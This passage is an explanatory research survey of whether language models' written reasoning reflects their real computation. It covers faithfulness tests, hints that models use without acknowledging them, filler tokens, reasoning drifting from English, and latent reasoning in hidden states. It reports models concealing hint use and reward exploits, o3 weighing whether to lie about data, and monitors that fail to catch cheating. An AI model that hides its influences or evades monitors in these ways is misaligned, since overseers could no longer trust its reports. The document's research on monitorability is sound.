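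In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those people own at least four. The right answer is 24 per cent of 30 per cent, or 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the model's written steps but left the question unchanged, the model followed the altered steps and calculated 6 per cent. That was not among the options, so it chose 4.67 per cent.

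The table's last two columns show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers made the cut or inserted the mistake.

| Questions | Right without working | Right with working | Answer changed by a cut | Answer changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
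| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model's answers depended on its written working in algebra, but only a little in easy science. The science result was almost inevitable, because if a model is right 96 per cent of the time both with and without working, its two answers can differ on at most 8 per cent of questions. A low rate of difference may only mean that the model could already answer the questions without working.

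On the logic questions, the written steps changed many answers but barely changed accuracy, so text can determine an answer without making it more likely to be correct.

Larger models depended less on their written steps. On seven of the eight sets, writing out steps changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. Models also depended less on the steps when addition problems were easier.

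Lanham and colleagues also replaced the written steps with rows of dots, which brought no gain in accuracy. They then had a model reword the steps without seeing the question, and accuracy stayed about the same. In the model tested, at least, the benefit of the steps came neither from the extra computation that longer text allows nor from a code hidden in their wording.

These chains were far shorter than the thousands of tokens that reasoning models now write. The test with mistakes is also limited because a model that carries on writing may notice the error and repair it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) prevents this by corrupting one step and deleting everything after it. Even when the answer changes, the model may have used more than its written text to reach it, as *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out.

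### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can also introduce an influence on the model's answer and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and co-authors built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the feature affected the model's answers but did not appear in its reasoning.

Chen and co-authors tried this on reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). In a further experiment, a model that had learned to exploit hints through reward training mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

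Young repeated the hint test on 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as having influenced a model if the model gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
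|---|---|
| The model itself chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The average was 69.7 per cent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Size explained little of this variation.

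DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was more generous about what counted as an acknowledgement, and the model may have been updated. A second judging method, which began by searching for telltale phrases, gave 97.3 per cent for the professor hint instead of 53.9. A model can mention the professor without admitting that the hint changed its answer, and the two methods treat such cases differently. Percentages like these are better for comparing hints or models within one study than for estimating how honest a model's reasoning is.

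By a rough keyword count, 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

If a hint changed the answer but the written steps don't mention it, the steps left out something that mattered. The written steps may still have contributed to the answer, since a model might work through a chemistry problem and use the professor's opinion only to choose between two answers that seemed about equally likely.

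Sometimes, though, a model seems to form a judgement before it starts writing and to keep it throughout. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examined how four models weigh sources. The models responded to whether a source's methods sounded respectable, but treated statistically impossible figures much like valid ones, whether or not they reasoned in writing first.

### Dots in place of words

If extra tokens help only by giving a network room to compute, meaningless ones should work too. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that they sometimes do. A small transformer had to determine whether a list of numbers contained three whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because their first digits add up to 10, and so do their second digits.

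When the list had 12 three-digit numbers, a network was right 66 per cent of the time if it answered at once, which is close to guessing, and every time if a row of dots came before the answer. The network can use each dot's hidden state to store the sum of a different pair of numbers in one layer, then check in the next layer whether a third number completes the set.

The network learned this only when half of its training examples showed real written steps in which every pair could be added independently. When trained on dots alone, it did no better than a network without them. The same was true in nearly every run when it was trained on written steps where later ones depended on earlier ones. Dots, like the numbers added to Astra's prompts, cannot replace a long series of dependent steps.

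At the time, commercial language models gained nothing from dots. More recently, *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that two large, openly available models benefit from them without any special training.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, with filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a system of equations | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |
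| Last letter of a region's capital | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| Adding two facts, such as atomic numbers | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |

Counting or reciting the alphabet helped about as much as dots, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because the model could not work on a question it had not read. A Qwen model of similar scale improved only slightly on one task and not at all on addition.

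Brauer and colleagues then looked for the missing reasoning in the hidden states at the dots. When the model had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, for instance, tungsten's number tended to appear at the early dots and carbon's at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got such a question wrong, the hidden states usually contained both numbers but not the sum.

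To test whether these states affected the answer, the researchers copied them from one problem into another. On the equations, this changed the answer about 35 per cent of the time, but the model gave the other problem's exact answer in only 6 per cent of cases.

They also compared dots with written working on the equations. With dots, the intermediate values formed in the same order as when the model answered immediately, from earlier layers to later ones, but were spread over more tokens. With written working, each value formed right before the model wrote it down. Dots seem to stretch a single pass, whereas written working divides the problem into stages. A model that benefits from dots may therefore still benefit from words for a different reason.

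### Working that belongs to another problem

Training networks on written steps that look right but have nothing to do with the question has produced a stranger result. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find routes through mazes of 30 by 30 squares. The written steps were a log of A\*, a standard search procedure, listing each square it considered and that square's estimated distance to the goal. A program can check such a log line by line, which it can't do with English prose.

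For some networks, the researchers shuffled the logs, so that each maze came with its own correct route but the log of a different maze.

| Working in the training examples | Mazes without loops | Mazes with random walls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | not reported |
| The log for the same maze | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| The log for another maze | 83.3% | 89.1% |

Networks trained on the shuffled logs never wrote a log that was a valid search of the maze they were given, yet they did at least as well as networks trained on the correct logs. So their answers cannot have depended on what the logs would mean to a human reader.

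The tokens may have given the network room for extra computation, as dots do. They may also have carried useful information in a code unrelated to their apparent meaning. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues against ruling out the second possibility, and suggests treating reasoning tokens as a record that carries a computation from one pass to the next, whatever they mean in English. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers would have to alter a shuffled log while the network was writing it and see whether the route changed.

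Consistency among the logs may also matter. When Valmeekam and colleagues increased the share of logs they shuffled, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share approached 100 per cent.

By contrast, for the networks trained on the right logs, 97.7 per cent of correct routes on the loop-free mazes followed a fully valid log. On the mazes with random walls, the figure was 81.1 per cent, and it fell to 43.4 per cent after reward training, even as accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent. The standard is strict, since one illegal step invalidates a log of thousands of tokens, and a network could still use the rest of that log.

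The content of the written steps sometimes matters. Networks that tracked rearranged objects did no better than chance when their training chains left out some of the running results. Whether content matters probably depends on the task. A network can search a maze from many squares at once, much as the Sokoban agent extended its plans from boxes and targets at the same time. For that kind of task, room to compute may be enough, whatever the steps contain.

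### Needing to write and tending to write

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* draws a distinction that explains much of this. On some tasks, a model can't succeed without writing out its steps. On others, it could answer directly but tends to write them anyway. A reader can be sure that the text contains some of what led to the answer only when the steps are necessary.

Asking for the answer with no working shows roughly which case applies. Without working, the model in Lanham's study lost a third of its correct algebra answers and none of its easy science ones. Cutting the text also changed the most answers in algebra and the fewest in easy science. Larger models can answer more questions directly, so it makes sense that they depended less on their working. Copying an answer from a hint takes no steps, so a model has no need to write about the hint. Steps that earlier models needed can also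 become habit in newer ones, since GPT-6 Astra can answer many questions directly that earlier models could not.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) is consistent with this. In 13 evaluations, a second model read the first model's reasoning and tried to predict, for example, whether it had cheated or used a hint. The second model did far better with the reasoning than with only the actions and answers, and longer reasoning helped more. At a similar level of ability, a small model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. The small model does less computation per token, so it probably has to write down more of its intermediate steps.

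Chen and co-authors found that reasoning which hid a hint tended to be longer, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's result. But they compared different responses, while OpenAI varied how much effort each model put in. A model may write more when it has to justify a hinted answer, and still disclose more, on average, when it puts in more effort. Young found no consistent link between length and acknowledgement across models.

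The distinction does not explain why one model acknowledged 90 per cent of its hints and another only 40, because the hints were the same and none required any writing. That difference presumably comes from the models' training. The distinction also does not explain the results on the logic questions, where the text influenced the model's answer without helping it get the answer right.

Most seriously, the text can mislead even when the model needs it. For example, a model might have to write out a long calculation but never mention why it chose the starting figure. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures of this general kind, in which a monitor missed what it was meant to detect even though the model demonstrably needed the text to reach its answer. Reasoning made up after the model had reached its answer therefore cannot explain these failures.

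### People's explanations of their own choices

People are also unreliable about their own reasons. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings in a row. The shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they cited quality, and when the researchers suggested that position might have influenced them, nearly all denied it.

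The shoppers' explanations are much like that of a model that follows a planted hint but attributes its answer to its knowledge of chemistry. They are even more like Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 in a sum it had computed another way, because both explained something already done.

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it is more like a sum worked out on scrap paper than a shopper's explanation given afterwards. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, which evaluates AI models, recommends thinking of it as a scratchpad for memory and planning. Scrap paper may not show why someone did the sum, but it can still contain the figures that produced the total.

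## Does further training push written reasoning away from ordinary language?

When training rewards only the final answer, a chain of thought only has to be usable by the model that writes it, so many researchers expect models to move away from ordinary language as training continues. So far, models trained this way have mixed languages, dropped words and given some words new meanings. There is little evidence that the stranger changes help them, and one of the most striking reports of unreadable reasoning probably came from a faulty installation of the model.

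### Why the wording might drift

A program that checks answers gives the same reward whether the written reasoning is clear or garbled. GRPO, the method used to train R1-Zero, reinforces every token in a correct response, so a pointless word that happens to appear in several correct responses can become more common.

Charges for length push more directly towards shorter text. Developers pay for every token a model generates, so many of them penalise long responses. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used a penalty of this kind. The model answers a question several times, and if all the answers are right, response $i$ earns

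$$r_i=1-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\text{med}}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\text{med}}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is its length, $\ell_{\text{med}}$ is the median length and $\ell_{\max}$ is the longest. Responses shorter than the median earn the full 1. If the median is 600 tokens and the longest response is 1,000, a response of 800 tokens earns 0.5 and the longest earns nothing, although it is right. The formula only counts tokens, so a model gains as much by leaving out ten small grammatical words as by leaving out ten words of unnecessary checking.

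### What keeps it close to human language

A model that learned from human text will almost never write a passage in an invented language, so training will rarely have one to reward.

Small updates and the penalty for moving away from a reference copy also restrain a model's drift. But DeepSeek kept replacing R1-Zero's reference copy with the latest version of the model, so the penalty could slow the drift without limiting how far it eventually went.

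Other stages of training can restore readable prose. DeepSeek trained R1 on demonstrations in a conversational style. After a first round of reward training, the company trained the model on selected responses and ordinary writing tasks, then ran a second round of reward training.

Developers could also reward or penalise the content of the reasoning, but this changes what a model writes without reliably changing what it does.

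### Mixing languages

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages, especially those two.

To discourage the habit in R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. If 90 of 100 words are in English and English is the target, the model receives an extra reward of 0.9. DeepSeek tested the reward's effect on performance using a seven-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's outputs. The reward made little difference to the model's mathematics and slightly worsened its programming. R1 is far larger, so the effect on it could be different.

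*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) used 500 mathematics problems in English and Chinese to compare models from different stages of training. Models trained with rewards for correct answers mixed languages most, followed by base models, then models trained on demonstrations and human preferences. Rewarding correct answers therefore seems to have increased the language mixing already present in base models.

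Mixing can be useful when a model knows one language better than another. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that R1 still mixed languages despite the consistency reward, and that models did significantly better on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese when they had to reason in Latin or Chinese script. *x1* (2026) reports that a model trained to adapt its thinking across languages gained slightly more on problems where its mixing had increased. On one set of competition problems, the net gain was 0.85 per cent where mixing had increased and 0.11 per cent where it had decreased. These results don't show that the mixing caused the gains.

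The change is larger in the newer GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI programming model from February 2026. According to its system card, the testing company Apollo Research found that 0.55 per cent of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, 34 times the rate for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, which suggests that the model was still using them as words. They were also more common when its reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops, so at least some of the mixing probably reflects a malfunction.

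### Gibberish from a faulty host

Someone who knows both English and Chinese can still read a mix of the two. In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a researcher who writes as Jozdien reported reasoning that is harder to read. One passage from DeepSeek-R1 begins "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts" and the rest is no clearer.

The blogger nostalgebraist suspected that the company running the model for Jozdien had set it up badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, he ran the same code on the same 100 science questions with a different host. GPT-4o again graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. The average score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. About a fifth of the responses from the original host had scored 7 or more, but none from the new host scored above 5.

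On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, the share of wrong answers also fell, from 78 per cent originally to 48 per cent with the new host. If the gibberish had been an efficient private language, the model would probably have done worse without it.

Jozdien found the rerun convincing and accepted that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. But he pointed out that garbled text could still help a model, even if clear text would help it more. In the paper, R1 also became much less accurate when he deleted the illegible parts of its reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because deleting them leaves the model with an unfamiliar kind of text, which could lower its accuracy even if the deleted parts were useless.

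Researchers have also produced gibberish deliberately in small models. *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters that was trained with reinforcement learning to solve school mathematics problems. When the researchers made its choice of tokens much more random during training, words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" began to appear throughout its reasoning. Its accuracy held steady or rose, and the working between the odd words remained readable, so the model had apparently learned to ignore them.

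In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for differing from their starting versions. The models often wrote a clear solution and then added hundreds of junk tokens, such as repeated punctuation, which earned the reward without disturbing the reasoning. The researchers caution that a model might learn to use such tokens in a longer training run.

### Old words with new meanings

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, is the best-known case of odd wording in a commercial system. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes it writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" while deciding whether to lie about scientific data.

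In March 2026, OpenAI published an analysis of o3 during its reward training, before any safety training. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" were rare at first but became more common, and they increasingly referred to whatever the model supposed was monitoring or grading it, instead of to something in the task. The sentences looked fairly normal, so the researchers had to read many transcripts to notice the change. Such a shift in meaning is harder to detect than gibberish, because a reader who takes "watchers" literally may not realise that anything is missing.

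The repetitive phrases may have another cause. In the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a researcher who worked on the o3 studies says the phrases seem to come almost entirely from safety training, which included examples of written reasoning. If so, training on written examples does not always make reasoning more readable.

Another commenter, who has read reasoning from many companies' models, finds the reasoning of OpenAI's models unusually strange. He says models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and others stay much closer to ordinary English, even though some are more capable than o3. The o3 researcher replies that those companies may have trained their models to write readably without disclosing it. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies rarely disclose how they train a model's written reasoning.

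### What happens when length costs reward

Anwar and colleagues applied their length penalty to GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, for 200 steps of training on science questions. Another model then graded its reasoning from 0 to 4 each for coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer) and legibility (whether a person can follow it). The combined score is the square root of their product.

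| | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical length of reasoning on science questions, in tokens | 681 | 315 | 230 |
| Coverage and legibility on science questions, out of 4 | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Correct answers, science | 50.4% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| Correct answers, competition mathematics | 77.9% | 60.8% | 58.8% |

The model cut its reasoning by two-thirds, but the combined score for legibility and coverage fell by less than a tenth. Even that drop may have come mostly from leaving out steps, without the text becoming harder to read. A chain with full marks for legibility and 3 out of 4 for coverage scores $\sqrt{4\times3}\approx3.46$, close to the final average. Accuracy also fell, especially in mathematics, which suggests that the model did not find a code that packed the same reasoning into fewer tokens.

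A further stage of training rewarded the model for reasoning that made its answer easier to predict. On the science questions, this restored 56 per cent of the lost score while keeping 80 per cent of the reduction in length. So short reasoning can be more or less informative, depending on what training rewards.

The small-model researchers found no good examples of what they had hoped tight token budgets would produce, which was reasoning that was unreadable but still worked. With a budget of 50 tokens, one model learned to write almost exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped doing useful calculations. When the researchers lowered the budget gradually, another model shortened its responses to about 180 tokens. These were generally legible, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80 per cent to 47 per cent.

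One commenter on their work got strange language by pushing his model to write more. Its reasoning had been getting shorter, so he penalised it for straying too far from a target length. A target of about 600 tokens gave normal text, 1,000 gave odd text and 1,600 gave nonsense. The model seems to have padded its reasoning to reach the target once it had nothing useful to add. This is only an anecdote, as he had deleted his logs, but it suggests that pressure to write more can also damage the wording.

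### Shorthand and inner speech

The closest parallel to Vygotsky's condensed inner speech comes from DeepSeek V3.2, which was trained with a length penalty and a language-consistency reward. *The unintelligibility is ours* examines its reasoning on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model begins in nearly complete sentences. Later it drops verbs, especially forms of "to be", and leaves out the spaces in lists such as "1,2,3,4".

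Vygotsky's explanation, that the speaker already knows the subject, may also apply to the model. V3.2 becomes terser once it has set out the puzzle, and the earlier text remains available to later passes. But the model may have learned some of this terseness from human writing, since people's notes get shorter for the same reason.

Some of the shorthand doesn't save tokens. V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", but each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out. A model copying human notes would be more likely to choose these abbreviations than one inventing an efficient code, because people save effort by writing fewer letters.

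The occasional Chinese words also look copied. In one case, the model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 (roughly, "don't know either"). The last characters sound alike, so a person typing by pronunciation could easily choose the wrong one. The model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the mistake from text that people typed.

Compression alone does not make reasoning less language-like. "Dg" still means the dog each time it appears, and the model can still combine it with other symbols to say something new. Others may struggle to read this shorthand, but it has the two properties of words that matter here, and gibberish has neither. The new uses of "watchers" fall in between, because the model still uses the word in sentences but its meaning changed during training.

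### Is English useful, or is training too weak to replace it?

Some researchers think models still reason in English only because current training is weak. Reward gives a model very little information, often a single right-or-wrong signal for thousands of tokens, so it may be unable to move the model far from what it learned by reading. On this view, much more powerful training would lead models to a better language, because there is no reason English should be the best one for a machine to reason in.

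*The unintelligibility is ours* takes the other view. People who solve hard problems often invent notation, as they did for calculus, but they add it to a language they already have. Lojban, a language designed to be less ambiguous than ordinary ones, has not featured in important scientific discoveries. English can also carry more information than it does in a typical chain of thought, since a good essay is far denser. One weakness of this argument is that people need a shared language, while a model reasoning privately does not.

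The invented codes of Ramji and colleagues give some support to both views. They show that a model can reason in a medium more compact than English. But the researchers had to train the model specifically to use the codes, which mainly shortened its reasoning rather than making it more accurate.

Researchers have mostly found mixed languages, shorthand, a few shifts in meaning, and gibberish that helps the model little or not at all. It is still a prediction that models will come to reason better in a language people can't read. To test it, the researchers who studied small models suggest training two copies of a base model on the same reasoning, with the odd passages left in for the first copy and removed for the second. If the first copy solved more problems, that would show the odd passages are useful. Repeating the test at several points in a long run of reward training would show whether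 they become more useful.

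## Can reasoning in hidden states replace reasoning in words?

Several research teams have trained models to carry out intermediate reasoning steps in hidden states instead of words. The best of these models do about as well on school mathematics as models that write out their reasoning, and they answer sooner. But they learned from written solutions, and the problems take only a few steps each, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens on a hard problem.

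### Feeding a hidden state back in

The best-known early design is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", from *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024). A language model normally starts each forward pass from the token that the previous pass produced, but Coconut starts from the last hidden state instead.

A marker after the question switches the model to reasoning in hidden states, and another switches it back to words after a fixed number of them. With 12 layers and six hidden states, a calculation can run through the model seven times, for a total of 84 layers, before the model writes a word.

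Human text contains no hidden states for a model to copy, so Hao and colleagues started with written solutions and gradually removed the steps. The model first learned to write every step. In the next stage, one hidden state replaced the first step. In the stage after that, two replaced the first two, and so on. Training scored only the remaining words, so the hidden states had to help predict those words but did not have to encode the missing steps.

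Hao and colleagues tested Coconut with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on puzzles that require finding a path of up to six steps through a web of related concepts. A version that wrote out its reasoning often invented links or followed real ones to the wrong place. Coconut got more answers right, and improved as hidden states replaced more of the written steps. Hao and colleagues found signs that a hidden state can represent several possible next steps at once, which lets the model rule out bad ones later.

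### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer adds computation within each forward pass. In the earlier example, a four-layer network ran layers 2 and 3 three times, which gave it a depth of 1 + (3 × 2) + 1 = 8 but no new parameters. After the final layer, the model outputs a token as usual.

This last step makes a looped transformer less radical than Coconut. Coconut can go from pass to pass without writing anything, while a looped transformer with a fixed number of loops just has a longer forward pass. Astral Codex Ten points out that a developer could get the same depth by building an eight-layer network instead.

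However, this depends on what each loop can read at earlier tokens. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) describes a design in which each loop reads only what the same loop stored at earlier tokens, so a result from the last loop can return to the first only as a written token. If the first loop could also read what the last loop had stored, a calculation could continue from token to token without being written out, much as in Coconut. The number of layers in one pass would then understate how long the model could reason without writing.

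Zhou and Lu also prove that, in their construction, running the loop $L$ times per token divides the number of written tokens by $L$. A calculation that needs 1,000 tokens when the loop runs once per token would need 250 when it runs four times. The proof shows that suitable networks exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them.

### What a loop is worth

Running a layer again takes as much computation as running a new one, but it adds no parameters for storing what the model learns. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) measured how much a model loses as a result.

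They trained 116 language models that each put every token through 20 layers. The ordinary models had 20 different layers. The looped ones had two layers at each end that ran once, and made up the other 16 by running eight layers twice, four layers four times or two layers eight times. All of them needed about the same computation per token at a given width. Schwethelm and colleagues then fitted a formula for the number of parameters an ordinary model would need to do equally well:

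$$N_{\text{equivalent}}=N_{\text{once}}+r^{\varphi}N_{\text{loop}}$$

Here $N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters in the layers that run once, $N_{\text{loop}}$ is the number in the loop, and $r$ is the number of times the loop runs. Repeating a layer would help as much as adding a new one if $\varphi$ were 1, and would not help at all if $\varphi$ were 0.

The best-fitting exponent was 0.46, so running layers four times makes them worth $4^{0.46}$, or about 1.9, times as many ordinary layers. A model with four ordinary layers and four layers looped four times is therefore equivalent to an ordinary model with roughly 4 + 1.9 × 4 = 11.6 layers, but takes as much compute to run as one with 20. A looped model with 410 million parameters did as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

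The exponent depends on how the model is built and trained. Adding parallel paths between the loops raised it to 0.65. Adjusting the model using only the last few loops during training, a common way to save computation, lowered it to 0.38. The disadvantage persisted in a test with about 20 times the largest training budget in the main experiment.

These figures measure error in predicting text, which depends on knowledge as well as reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues cite other work in which looped models did worse on factual knowledge than ordinary models with the same computation, but as well or better on tests of reasoning. Looping may therefore help reasoning more than the exponent of 0.46 suggests.

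### Learning to take steps without writing them

On one artificial task, looped layers worked better than the same number of different layers. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave small networks a shuffled list of links joining 16 points in a circle. The network had to start at one point, follow as many as 15 links and output the point it reached.

A network with four layers looped eight times learned the task in all five training runs, while a network with 32 different layers and about eight times as many parameters failed in all five. With smaller training updates, the larger network learned the task in four of five runs, so it could do the task but was harder to train.

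Sesodia and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to read the intermediate points from the hidden states. In the looped network, the points appeared one after another as the calculation went through the layers. In a 32-layer network that succeeded at following four links, they all appeared near the end, between layers 26 and 30. The researchers also copied hidden states from a problem with a different starting point into the looped network, and found that its answer depended on these intermediate states.

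The looped network learned to work step by step, although the researchers never showed it the intermediate points or scored it on them during training. This is better evidence that steps are useful than that words are. The researchers did help the network by building the loop and starting training with problems of only one link.

### Matching written reasoning on school mathematics

For larger models, the best results come from combining loops with written solutions. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) presents a method called LOTUS, which puts 150 placeholder tokens between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, and runs the whole model over them six times. The model processes all 150 positions at once, so the delay depends mostly on the number of loops.

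In training, each block stands for one step of a written solution, and each position in the block stands for one token of that step. After the last loop, the training procedure scores how well the hidden state at each position predicts the token for that position. When the trained model answers a question, it writes none of these tokens and works directly from the hidden states.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The earlier method, like Coconut, produces its hidden states one after another.

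| Model | No reasoning steps | Written reasoning | Earlier hidden-state method | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 19.1% | 42.7% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 28.8% | 58.4% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 38.3% | 71.5% | 62.3% | 70.0% |

The earlier method matched written reasoning in the smallest model but fell more than nine points behind in the largest. LOTUS stayed within about 1.5 points of written reasoning at every size. In a model with three billion parameters, LOTUS averaged 63.9 per cent on three other sets of mathematics problems, slightly higher than the 62.1 per cent for written reasoning.

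LOTUS spent 133 milliseconds reasoning on each problem, while a model that wrote its steps as short equations took 339, or 2.5 times as long. When the written steps were full sentences, LOTUS took 141 milliseconds and the other model took 964, or 6.9 times as long, with almost equal accuracy. Full sentences use many more tokens, but LOTUS still needed only six loops.

LOTUS scored 70.0 per cent when trained with written solutions, but the same looped model scored 63.3 per cent when Fan and colleagues trained it only on final answers. When they turned the hidden states back into text, the model's top choice of token matched the written solution at 70.9 per cent of positions. Some states also gave a fair probability to numbers from valid solutions the model had not seen.

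LOTUS therefore reasons without writing, though its reasoning still involves words to some extent. Its readable hidden states don't show that hidden reasoning naturally becomes verbal, because its training was designed to push them towards the words of a solution.

It is also unclear how well LOTUS would do on longer problems. In GSM8K, 99 per cent of solutions have at most six steps, which is why Fan and colleagues chose six blocks. A competition problem might take hundreds of steps, and the number can't be known in advance.

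A similar method for programming saved even more time. Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to refine 64 vectors in two loops before writing a program. It averaged 63.6 per cent on four tests, compared with 63.2 per cent for a model trained to write out its reasoning, and its reasoning phase was about 42 times shorter. But a model trained to give only the answer scored 62.7 per cent, so written reasoning added just half a point on these tests, and matching it is not much of an achievement. The method also depended on written reasoning, because the model learned to produce vectors that another network had made from human-readable solutions.

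### When more loops do not help

A model that reasons in text can write more when a problem is harder. A looped model could in principle run more loops, but this often fails.

LOTUS scored 70.0 per cent with the six loops used in training and 69.3 per cent with seven. In the programming experiments, Grau García and colleagues trained simpler versions of their model with different numbers of loops. The average score rose only from 62.9 per cent with one loop to 63.2 with three, then fell to 61.2 with six.

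*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger decline in Ouro-1.4B, a language model designed with loops. After eight loops, its accuracy on GSM8K was 20.47 per cent below its peak.

To find out why, Yang and colleagues trained small looped networks to add four-digit numbers. In some designs, the numbers in the hidden state grew with every loop until the network could no longer use them. In others, the hidden state stayed within bounds but settled on values that gave wrong answers. A good looped model should reach a state that gives the right answer and stay there if it runs more loops.

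Yang and colleagues therefore varied the number of loops during training and added a penalty to make the hidden state settle. With this training, Ouro's drop after eight loops was 8.26 per cent, and its best score improved by 4.01 per cent. The model became less likely to lose a correct answer it had already found, but extra loops still did not steadily improve its results on these problems.

### Which problems suit which kind of reasoning

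Xu and Sato (2026) prove in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that hidden-state reasoning has an advantage on problems with many parts that a network can work on at once. For example, a large enough looped model can add eight numbers in three loops by combining them in pairs, while a model that writes one result at a time needs seven steps.

In general, the number of written steps in the construction grows with the total number of operations, while the number of loops grows with the length of the longest chain of dependent operations. Repeated squaring would therefore gain nothing from this parallelism, because each step needs the previous result.

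Xu and Sato express the difference in terms of circuits. Let $\mathsf{TC}^k$ be the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve with a depth proportional to $\log^k n$, where $n$ is the length of the input. For $k\ge1$, and with numbers stored to a precision that grows slowly with $n$,

$$\mathsf{Loop}(\log^k n)=\mathsf{TC}^k\qquad\qquad \mathsf{CoT}(\log^k n)\subseteq\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$$

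With the same number of iterations, looped models can solve every problem that written reasoning can. They can solve more if deeper circuits are more powerful, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. The result allows a different network for each input length, with larger networks for longer inputs. It also counts a loop as equal to a written step, although a loop reprocesses the whole text. Xu and Sato argue that the two still take about the same time because modern chips handle parallel work efficiently.

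They also trained small models on four tasks, with these results:

| Task | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining a series of 64 rearrangements | 100.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Deciding whether one point in a network leads to another | 99.0% | 81.0% | 100.0% |
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99.7% | 47.3% | 82.5% |
| Finding the fewest edits that turn one string into another | 90.7% | 76.5% | 94.8% |

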